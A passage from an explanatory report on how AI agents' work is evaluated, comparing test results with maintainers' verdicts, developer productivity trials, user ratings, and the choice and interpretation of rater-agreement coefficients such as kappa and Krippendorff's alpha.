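Some of the rejected patches were nearly good enough. The maintainers also rated each patch's progress towards being mergeable, from 0% to 100%. About 85% of the human patches scored at least 80%, although only 68% were acceptable as they stood. METR's figures imply that nearly 60% of the agents' patches that passed the tests also scored at least 80%, although maintainers accepted only 38% of them.

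### Test results against verdicts

Measuring how often tests and maintainers disagree in each direction also requires maintainers' verdicts on patches that failed the tests. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue on which valid work had failed the tests.

| | Maintainer accepts | Maintainer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | about 100 | about 165 |
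| Failed the tests | about 1 | about 30 |

A patch in the top left cell is ready to use. The agent did the work, and the user only had to check it.

The top right cell is the largest, and how much these rejections matter to a user depends on the maintainer's reason. Someone who needs a script for one afternoon can ignore clumsy code, but it will make every later change harder for a team that maintains the software for ten years. If the maintainer found a bug, the patch is more dangerous than one that failed the tests, because a user who relies on the tests will install it without knowing about the bug.

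In the bottom left cell, the user discards good work because it fails the tests. This seems to be rare on SWE-bench Verified, whose creators removed many overly strict tests. It could happen much more often on a benchmark without that screening.

Patches in the bottom right cell do the least harm because the tests give a clear warning. They may still be worth keeping as a first draft if repairing them takes 48 minutes and starting over takes 78.

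The two rows can't simply be added together, because the maintainers saw all the passing patches but only a few of the failing ones, and METR didn't choose those few at random. The five models made about 465 usable attempts, of which about 200 failed. If maintainers accepted one in 27 of the failed attempts, the bottom row of the full table would have about 7 acceptances and 193 rejections. The correlation between passing and acceptance would then be about 0.4, half of the 0.82 in the simulated data for the Outcome Alignment Score.

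Inconsistent or strict reviewing explains only part of the shortfall. If all 265 passing patches had been as good as the human ones, the maintainers would have accepted 68% of them, or 180. If they had also accepted none of the failing patches, the correlation between test results and maintainers' verdicts would have been about 0.7. The rest of the difference comes from things maintainers care about that the tests don't measure.

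Merge rates from ordinary work show a smaller gap between agents and people. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) examined pull requests meant to make software faster, and found that projects had merged 57% of the agents' and 65% of the humans'. The median wait for merged requests was 2.65 hours for human work and 0.03 hours, or less than two minutes, for agents' work. Hardly anyone can review a patch carefully that quickly, so many developers had probably checked the agent's work before opening the request, or merged it on trust. These acceptances are therefore weaker evidence of quality than the verdicts METR paid for.

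The newest model in METR's sample dates from September 2025, and current models may do better with maintainers. But when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, none met the standard that Epoch AI applies to its employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities.

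### Developers who felt faster and were slower

A patch can pass every test and satisfy its maintainer without saving anyone time. METR measured time in a randomised trial from February to June 2025, in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. The projects averaged more than ten years old and over a million lines of code. Before each task, the developers predicted how long it would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI tools. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long they had worked.

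| | Effect of AI on working time |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured effect runs from 2% to 39% more time, so the slowdown could have been small. But even the lower end is far from the developers' estimate.

The developers knew roughly how long they had spent with AI, but they overestimated how long the same task would have taken without it, which they never got to see. If a task takes 100 minutes alone and 119 with AI, a developer who believes AI saved 20% must think it would have taken 149 minutes alone. One possible reason is that waiting for an AI tool and correcting its code takes less effort than writing the code, so it seems to take less time. Another partial explanation, suggested by the earlier review of 15 patches, is that developers may see that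 an agent has got the core of a task right and underestimate the work still needed on tests, documentation and style.

The trial shows that a group of experts can be wrong about whether AI tools speed up or slow down their own work, even immediately after doing it. Its results can't be used to estimate how much time today's tools save.

### A follow-up that lost the keenest users

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that the ten developers returning from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out zero effect.

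The researchers consider these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part for that reason. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also put people off. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer described avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take twenty.

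Suppose AI shortens half of a developer's tasks by 40% and makes no difference to the other half, so the average saving is 20%. If the developer keeps half of the tasks AI helps with out of the experiment, the measured saving falls to 13%. The remaining tasks are still properly randomised, but the result applies only to them.

Other problems arose after the tasks were assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the hardest ones, the recorded times without AI are too short and the estimated saving is again too small. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy, couldn't easily tell how long they had spent on each task. Some also reported that the quality of the code and the amount of documentation depended on whether they had used AI, in which case the trial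 didn't compare times for equivalent work.

Becker and colleagues think it likely that AI was speeding up developers by early 2026 and that the true time saving is larger than their estimate. This is reasonable because the main biases they describe would make the estimate too low. But their view also rests partly on conversations with participants, and the first trial showed that developers' impressions of their own speed can be unreliable.

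Developers may have some idea of where AI helps most, even if they misjudge how much it helps. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the second trial and found an average speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

METR has since tried a design that avoids the problem of people refusing to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants all worked on making the same training script run faster and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Participants couldn't hold back tasks, and the script's running time was an objective measure of quality. But the result covers only one task, and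 because the study compares two models, it doesn't show how much time either saves compared with working without AI.

An agent that saves one developer time can also create work for another. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. Agents raised coding productivity, but reviews took longer, involved more comments and led to revisions more often, so the firms' software output rose less than their coding productivity. A developer who rates an agent highly may not know how long a colleague spends reviewing its code.

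### Ratings during longer work

Most professionals pass work back and forth with an agent rather than handing over a whole project, and their opinion can change along the way. In *KOLAB*, Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026) recorded 50 professionals from 40 occupations, including architects, lawyers and sound designers, in two sessions each. The participants brought problems from their own jobs and worked on them mainly with Claude. At each of the 508 steps in these sessions, they rated the quality of the output and their satisfaction with the collaboration from 1 to 5, though some ratings are missing.

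| Rating | Satisfaction | Output quality |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54.9% | 53.5% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 31.0% |
| 3 or lower | 15.3% | 15.5% |

The researchers also recorded what people did with the agents' output. In the 692 cases they could classify, participants used it unchanged 65.9% of the time, modified it 19.1% and rejected it 15.0%. Lawyers modified the output in 41% of their cases, about twice the share in any other field.

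People changed or rejected about a third of the outputs but rated only about 15% of steps 3 or lower for quality. Unless the low-rated steps contained far more outputs than the rest, many of the changed or rejected outputs must belong to steps rated 4 or 5. A step can go through several drafts and end well, so a high rating doesn't mean that the agent's output was usable as delivered.

Hayati and colleagues report that satisfaction and quality ratings rose and fell together. They also asked participants whether the agent had completed each step, but they don't report how the answers relate to the ratings. In one published example, an architect whose agent completed a design brief gave 4 for both quality and satisfaction. In another, a sound designer whose agent ran out of time while analysing a video gave 1 for both. A quality rating may not reflect how long the agent takes. In the sound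 designer's session, the agent spent about half an hour on its analysis, and by then the designer had finished most of the other work.

Even a strong correlation with completion would be hard to interpret, because the same person judged completion, quality and satisfaction. Participants were volunteers, and 37 of the 50 rated their familiarity with generative AI at 8 or more out of 10. People who dislike working with agents were probably less likely to sign up, which is the opposite of the selection effect in METR's second trial.

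With ratings so high, an automated grader can look accurate without distinguishing good steps from bad ones. Always guessing a satisfaction rating of 5 would give an average error of 0.68 points. None of the six models that Hayati and colleagues tested did better when they had only videos of the steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro came within 0.01 points of that result by predicting high ratings for nearly everything. Its average prediction was 4.83 for steps that people had rated 1 and 4.95 for those they had rated 5. Several models beat the constant guess once they had a graph of the workflow, made by hand by the researchers. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, had an average error of 0.59 with the video, graph and chat log together, but the rank correlation between its ratings and people's was only 0.30.

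A user's rating is the best available evidence of what it was like to work with the agent. It can reveal things that test results don't measure, such as whether the agent ignored corrections, interrupted at the wrong moment or made the work less tiring. It can also help predict whether the person will use the agent again. But users can't observe how long the job would have taken without the agent, and METR's first trial shows how wrong their guesses can be. They also can't report bugs they haven't noticed or the time a colleague will later spend on the result.

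### Choosing between tests and experts

Tests can be considered the more reliable measure because they give the same result every time. In the study of Django patches, researchers ran both sets of tests three times on each of the 90 patches in their final sample and got the same results each time. METR's maintainers, by contrast, rejected 32% of the human patches that their own projects had previously merged. Tests also apply the same standard to every model, cost little and can be rerun years later. Maintainers' standards may change, particularly as agents write more of the code they see, so comparing an acceptance rate from 2026 with one from 2028 would be risky.

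One argument for preferring expert verdicts is that tests miss the same things every time. A test suite that doesn't check documentation will ignore it in every run. AI companies also train models to pass automatic tests, which could improve the parts of the work that tests measure more than the rest. It's unclear from METR's data whether this is happening. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance rates, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

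Maintainers' verdicts are noisy, but they are a better measure than tests of whether someone can use a patch. Adding reviewers reduces the random error, and comparing the verdicts with those on human-written patches roughly corrects for strictness the reviewers share. Repeating the tests won't show that a patch is unreadable. Tests are more practical for tracking small changes between two versions of an agent, as long as the evaluator doesn't treat a gain in passes as an equal gain in usable work.

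A team can also use tests and maintainer review in sequence, because a failed test is strong evidence against a patch, while a passed test is only moderate evidence for it. On the estimates above, a team that had maintainers review all 465 attempts would find about 107 acceptable patches. If it sent them only the 265 that passed, it would avoid 43% of the reviews and miss about 7 of the 107. If it instead merged all 265 without review, it would merge about 165 that maintainers would have rejected.

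## What published agent evaluations report about rater agreement

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index report raw agreement between raters. METR's study of maintainers apparently had only one reviewer per patch, so it has no agreement figure. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and automated graders, and judged that only 11 report an appropriate agreement coefficient and explain the choice.

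| What the papers report about rater agreement | Papers |
|---|---|
| No recognised measure | 26 |
| A coefficient that doesn't fit the raters or the scale | 11 |
| Raw agreement only | 5 |
| A fitting coefficient, without a threshold or rationale | 2 |
| A fitting coefficient, with a threshold and rationale | 11 |

Of the 55 papers, 31 (56%) give no chance-corrected coefficient. Caban emphasises a figure of 26 (47%), which excludes the five papers that report only raw agreement. Adding the 13 papers with mismatched or incomplete coefficients brings the total to 44 (80%).

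Five of these papers contain no ratings of their own, and nine are benchmarks that score agents automatically, such as SWE-bench. Caban accepts that agreement between raters is undefined when a single fixed rule does the scoring. Of the other 41 papers, 17 (41%) lack a chance-corrected coefficient and 30 (73%) fall short in some way.

Automatic rules still need to be checked against human ratings. A rule that searches for the word "Paris" will accept the answer "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is". Caban cites an audit in which a grader of this kind had a kappa of only 0.05 with each of two human annotators, while the annotators had a kappa of 0.84 with each other. The kappa was 0.57 for a single language model and 0.43 for a panel of three models.

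### How far to trust the survey

Caban chose the papers to illustrate different ways of handling agreement, so the 80% doesn't estimate how common poor reporting is in the field. Three of the nine categories were defined by the expected result: benchmarks with automated scoring, formal agreement statistics, or a mismatched coefficient. The category totals suggest that including these three lowered the 80%, although Caban thinks it raised the figure. In those categories 16 of 25 papers fell short, compared with 28 of the other 30.

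Caban was also the only human coder. Three language models from different companies coded all the papers independently, and the four coders' agreement depended heavily on the question:

| Question about each paper | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Which coefficient does it report, if any? | 0.834 |
| How many raters were there, and did they change? | 0.371 |
| What kind of scale did they use? | 0.525 |
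| Is the reported coefficient used correctly? | 0.549 |

The count of papers without a coefficient is therefore fairly reliable, but the 80% figure is not, because the share of papers that fell short ranged from 60.7% to 84.4% depending on the coder. The paper acknowledges that an alpha of 0.549 is below the minimum of 0.67 that Caban recommends even for exploratory work. At these rates, two coders would have agreed on roughly 83% of the papers, which would have seemed acceptable without the correction for chance.

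The models also had to quote evidence for their answers, and 8% to 10% of the quotations did not appear in the paper being coded. A second human coder trained in statistics would have been a better test of whether Caban's judgments of misuse are right.

### The multiplied validity bound

Caban also proposes a formula for how problems at different stages of an evaluation combine:

overall validity ≤ validity of the tasks × validity of simulated users × validity of the judgments

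If the three values are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, overall validity can be at most their product, 0.42. Caban calls this a conceptual bound, not a proved theorem. It usefully illustrates that careful rating can't make up for badly chosen tasks, but the product shouldn't be treated as a measurement because the factors are different kinds of quantity: the overlap between two distributions of tasks, an intraclass correlation, and an agreement coefficient such as alpha. Caban does not calculate the product for any of the paper's benchmarks because none has a suitable value for the third factor.

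The formula can also be too pessimistic. In classical test theory, the correlation between a score and the thing it is meant to measure can be as high as the square root of the score's reliability. With a reliability of 0.64, the correlation could therefore be as high as 0.8, but multiplying by 0.64 would give a lower limit. In GDPval, chance-corrected agreement between two experts was about 0.3 to 0.4. Even with perfect tasks, the formula would put GDPval below 0.50, and Caban advises against relying on scores that low for important decisions without other evidence. Yet an average over 1,980 verdicts was precise enough to separate the two leading models.

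### Choosing a coefficient

Caban's rules for choosing a coefficient are more practical. They depend on how many raters took part, whether the same ones scored everything, whether any ratings are missing, and what kind of scale they used:

| Raters | Same raters for every output? | Ratings missing, or number per output varies? | Scale | Fitting coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Yes | No | Yes-or-no, or unordered categories | Cohen's kappa |
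| Two | Yes | No | Ordinal | Weighted kappa, or Krippendorff's alpha with ordinal distances |
| Two | Yes | No | Numerical | ICC for absolute agreement |
| Three or more | Yes or no | No | Yes-or-no, or unordered categories | Fleiss' kappa |
| Three or more | Yes or no | No | Ordinal or numerical | Krippendorff's alpha with ordinal or interval distances |
| Any number | Yes or no | Yes | Any | Krippendorff's alpha with distances that suit the scale |

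Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's kappa to panels of more than two raters. It calculates chance agreement from how often the whole panel uses each category, so the raters can change from one output to the next.

Of the 11 papers with a mismatched coefficient, five used an unweighted kappa on an ordered scale. Suppose two raters each score 20 outputs and agree exactly on 12 of them. Each gives six 1s, six 4s and eight 5s. In one version, all eight disagreements are a 4 against a 5. In the other, all eight are a 1 against a 5. Exact agreement is 60% in both versions, and chance agreement is 0.3² + 0.3² + 0.4² = 34%, so unweighted kappa is the same:

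(0.60 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) = 0.39

Weighted kappa compares the average distance between the two raters' marks with the distance expected by chance, which here is 1.74 points. The observed distance is 8 × 1/20 = 0.4 in the first version and 8 × 4/20 = 1.6 in the second:

1 − 0.4/1.74 = 0.77
1 − 1.6/1.74 = 0.08

The first pair of raters nearly agree, while the second pair do little better than chance. Caban recommends reporting both an unweighted and a weighted coefficient, since a much higher weighted value shows that most disagreements are small. Reports also need to state the weights, because the choice affects the result. Squared distances would give 0.93 for the first pair and −0.12 for the second.

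In *Neurodata Without Boredom* (Zhang and Branson, 2026), agents converted data from eight neuroscience studies into a common format. Two human evaluators each rated 1,236 of the agents' decisions on five levels, from "incorrect" to "better" than the reference solution. Most ratings were "match", meaning the decision agreed with the reference, so the evaluators would often have agreed by chance. Zhang and Branson therefore used weighted kappa, which was 0.473, while the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.607.

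When Zhang and Branson merged the five levels into acceptable and unacceptable, raw agreement was 90%. Their counts imply a kappa of about 0.55. Of the 159 decisions the first evaluator rated unacceptable, the second agreed on 95, or 60%. The 60% is more useful than the 90% to a scientist who wants to know how many errors the agents made, because it shows how often the second evaluator agreed with the first about a suspected error.

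Another four of the mismatched papers applied an agreement coefficient to repeated runs of the same model. This measures the model's consistency with itself rather than agreement between different raters.

Caban's rules are too strict in the common case where the same raters judge every item. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, had the same three experts judge 280 attempts by AI systems to carry out social science research. They report an average Cohen's kappa of 0.67 across the three pairs of experts. Caban would count this as a mismatch because all the pairs judged the same items, but Hallgren's guide to rater reliability presents it as acceptable in that situation.

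The average of the pairwise kappas is often close to Fleiss' kappa. If three raters accept 30%, 40% and 50% of outputs and each pair agrees on 80%, the average is 0.59 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.58. A more serious problem is that the single kappa of 0.67 covers three different judgments: whether a research question was feasible, whether the causal reasoning was credible, and whether the text matched the results. It doesn't show whether the experts agreed equally well on all three.

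### Where the thresholds come from

Zhu and colleagues call their kappa of 0.67 "substantial", a label from a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. On that scale, agreement is fair above 0.21, moderate above 0.41 and substantial above 0.61. Caban objects that the scale was designed for behavioural science and has no special authority for judging AI.

Caban instead recommends an alpha of at least 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for ratings of safety, bias and risk, and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system is deployed or complies with a regulation. The 0.67 comes from Krippendorff's work on content analysis, where 0.667 is the minimum for tentative conclusions and 0.800 is the threshold for reliable ones. Assigning 0.70 and 0.80 to particular uses is Caban's own proposal. Caban also proposes an ICC of at least 0.70 for a separate check of simulated users against real ones, and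 calls that figure a round number just above 0.67.

These cut-offs are conventions too, and their importance depends on how people use the ratings. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and two raters each decide whether an output is above or below average. If the reliability of one rater is r, they will reach opposite decisions with probability arccos(r)/π:

| Reliability of one rater | Opposite decisions |
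|---|---|
| 0.67 | 27% |
| 0.70 | 25% |
| 0.80 | 20% |

Raising rater agreement from 0.67 to 0.70 makes almost no difference. Even at 0.80, two raters put one output in five on opposite sides of the average, so one rater's verdict would be a poor basis for deciding whether to use a particular legal memo.

Estimating an agent's average score requires much less rater agreement than judging a single output. If each output gets one rating and the errors are independent, the number of outputs needed for a given precision is inversely proportional to the reliability of the ratings. An average over 100 outputs with a reliability of 0.80 is as precise as one over 119 outputs with a reliability of 0.67, or 200 with a reliability of 0.40. An evaluator whose ratings have a reliability below 0.67 can often compensate by using more outputs, as long as the raters don't share a bias and one rater's severity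 doesn't dominate the average. It makes more sense to set the reliability threshold according to whether a decision concerns one output or an average than to require 0.80 for every important decision.

### The same raters can look better or worse

A fixed threshold also ignores restriction of range, the drop in reliability when outputs are much alike. With an error variance of 0.5, reliability is

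2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8 when the outputs' variance is 2
0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5 when the outputs' variance is 0.5

The raters are equally accurate in both cases, and their marks for the same output typically differ by about one point (√(2 × 0.5) = 1). But only the first set of outputs would pass any of the thresholds.

An evaluator can therefore raise the coefficient by adding very bad outputs to the sample or by mixing agents. If the quality of each of two agents' outputs has a variance of 0.5, and their average quality differs by about 2.4 points, combining their outputs raises the variance to 2 and the reliability from 0.5 to 0.8. The 0.8 is correct for telling the two agents' outputs apart in a mixed pile, but reliability is still 0.5 for picking the better of two outputs from the same agent. Reporting the typical error in points alongside the coefficient would make this visible.

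Raw agreement has the opposite weakness, because it rises when everything gets nearly the same rating. In *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), two experts rated the quality of a sample of the benchmark's tasks and scoring rubrics from 1 to 5. Their average ratings were 4.46 and 4.53, and 95.9% of their paired ratings were within one point of each other. Li and colleagues describe this as strong agreement.

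With averages that high, two experts could do nearly as well by rating at random. Here are three invented distributions that all average 4.5:

| Share of 5s, 4s, 3s and 2s | Within one point by chance | Chance-corrected value of 95.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 32%, 6%, 2% | 89.1% | 0.62 |
| 55%, 40%, 5%, 0% | 94.5% | 0.25 |
| 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% | 100% | cannot be calculated |

The 95.9% could reflect respectable agreement or very little, depending on how often the experts used the lower marks. It also measures agreement about the tasks and rubrics, not about the agents' work, which a language model graded using the rubrics. Two experts can agree that a criterion is relevant and clear even if a grader applies it wrongly.

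### Intervals for coefficients

Papers often compare a coefficient with a threshold as if it were exact, but a coefficient from a few outputs is only an estimate. For two raters and a yes-or-no verdict, its standard error is approximately

√( p(1 − p)/n ) / (1 − c)

where p is the observed agreement, c the chance agreement and n the number of outputs. Say two clients judge 30 outputs, each accepts half, and they agree on 24. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6, with a standard error of 0.15 and a 95% interval of about 0.31 to 0.89. The data are compatible with poor agreement and with excellent agreement. With 300 outputs and the same percentages, the interval narrows to between 0.51 and 0.69.

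Bootstrapping gives a confidence interval without a special formula for each coefficient. The evaluator draws 30 outputs at random from the original 30, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. All the ratings of an output stay together. The evaluator then calculates kappa for the new sample, repeats the procedure several thousand times, and takes the range of the middle 95% of the results. In the example, the interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.87.

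Resampling has to keep related decisions together. The 1,236 decisions in the neuroscience study come from 206 subtasks, each of which agents attempted six times. If all the decisions were independent, the interval for the kappa of 0.55 would be about 0.47 to 0.63, which excludes the threshold of 0.67. If the two evaluators either agreed on all six attempts at a subtask or disagreed on all six, there would be only 206 independent observations, and the interval would be about 0.37 to 0.73, which includes the threshold. Resampling whole subtasks, with all six attempts, would account for this dependence. Resampling whole datasets would be safer if decisions about the same dataset are related, but eight datasets are too few for a trustworthy interval.

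Resampling outputs also leaves the raters unchanged. The interval covers how agreement might vary if the same two people judged other outputs, but not how it might vary with other experts, who could agree more or less than they did. With only two or three raters, no calculation can fix this. Bootstrapping can also fail when a verdict is rare, because some samples may contain no accepted outputs, and kappa is then undefined.

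### Errors that agreement doesn't reveal

Raters can agree because they received the same wrong information. For this reason, Tian, Yu and colleagues (2026) checked the evaluation itself as well as the agents' work in *Reliable Evaluation of AI Agents for Investment Research*. They ran three agents on 62 tasks, producing 186 records to grade. They used fixed rules to check what could be verified exactly, such as figures, and two automated graders with a rubric to judge the rest. Experts reviewed serious disagreements.

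| What the researchers checked | Records with a failure |
|---|---|
| Task, agent's work and criteria belong together | 0 (0%) |
| Reference information is correct and from the right period | 35 (18.8%) |
| The evidence needed for grading is complete and consistent | 28 (15.1%) |
| Grades follow the rules and match the stated reasons | 90 (48.4%) |

Because a record can fail more than one check, the share of records with at least one problem is somewhere between 48% and 82%. The researchers fixed every problem before accepting the scores. If a reference figure comes from the wrong financial year, two graders who both use it may agree perfectly that a correct report is wrong. Calculating kappa would not reveal this mistake, but checking the figure's source would.

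The two graders' scores needed further examination in 236 of 484 paired judgments, or 49%. Tian and colleagues propose corrections in only 35 of these cases, while the other 201 needed review. Producing final scores can therefore take a lot of checking.

Expert-reviewed adjustments changed the agents' scores only slightly but cut the second-placed agent's lead over the third from 1.8 points to 0.8 on a 100-point scale. If the researchers had published only the final scores, the graders would have appeared to agree completely.

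The neuroscience study gives another reason not to rely on agreement between automated graders. When given the reference solutions, graders based on Claude and Codex correlated at 0.73 with each other, but only at 0.46 to 0.50 with the human evaluators. They often marked a solution wrong because it differed superficially from the reference. A panel of these two graders would look more reliable than the two people did, partly because both graders do this.

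### Disagreement as information

Evaluators usually respond to low agreement by improving the instructions, training the raters or averaging more scores. This works when the disagreement comes from misreading, carelessness or a vague scale, but it can lose information when qualified raters understand the output equally well and want different things from it.

In a study that Caban cites, three certified psychiatrists rated language models' responses about mental health. Their ICCs ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, which is worse than chance. Caban concludes that the researchers hadn't defined the quality they were measuring precisely enough, and that lowering the threshold would be the wrong remedy. A more precise definition might help, but it could also produce agreement merely by choosing one psychiatrist's priorities over another's, for example by deciding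 in advance that an immediate referral is always better than continuing the conversation.

Evaluators can test whether disagreement is stable by asking each rater to score some of the same outputs again. Suppose the variance in quality that all raters recognise is 1, the variance from individual raters' lasting preferences for particular outputs is another 1, and the variance from ordinary inconsistency is 0.5. Then

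agreement of a rater with their own earlier scores = (1 + 1)/2.5 = 0.8
agreement between different raters = 1/2.5 = 0.4

Each rater here has consistent preferences, but those preferences differ from rater to rater. Averaging many raters would give a very stable score that may not match any one person's opinion. If raters' agreement with their own earlier scores were also only 0.4, the problem would be inconsistency, and averaging would be the right response.

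Raters' reasons also help, because an evaluator who records only that two raters disagreed can't tell whether the disagreement was over a defensible choice or an error. One decision in the neuroscience study was whether to keep recordings at their original rate or convert them all to a common one. Zhang and Branson consider both defensible, although their reference solution keeps the original rate. They also found agents that had swapped the labels for left and right, which is an error.

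An average can also hide a difference that matters to users. Suppose six lawyers score two memos. The first gets a 7 from everyone, and the second gets a 9 from four lawyers and a 3 from the other two, so both average 7. A firm that needs one standard memo for all its offices would probably choose the first, while a lawyer who shares the majority's taste would be better served by the second. For this reason, Guha proposes ranking models separately for individual lawyers.

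Not every disagreement between raters is legitimate. Whether a cited case exists is a matter of fact, and researchers whose raters were careless shouldn't excuse a low kappa by appealing to diverse perspectives. Requiring a minimum level of agreement for publication is also risky, because researchers can reach 0.80 by replacing the rater who disagrees or by narrowing the question until only uncontroversial features count.

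Caban's own survey reports disagreement well. Qwen, one of the three language models, often marked a paper's coefficient as correct when the other coders did not. It also broke one of the coding rules in 28% of the cases where the rule applied. Caban published the agreement for each pair of coders, which was 0.73 between Caban and the closest model but 0.41 between Caban and Qwen. A majority vote would have hidden both Qwen's rule violations and the papers on which the right answer was unclear.
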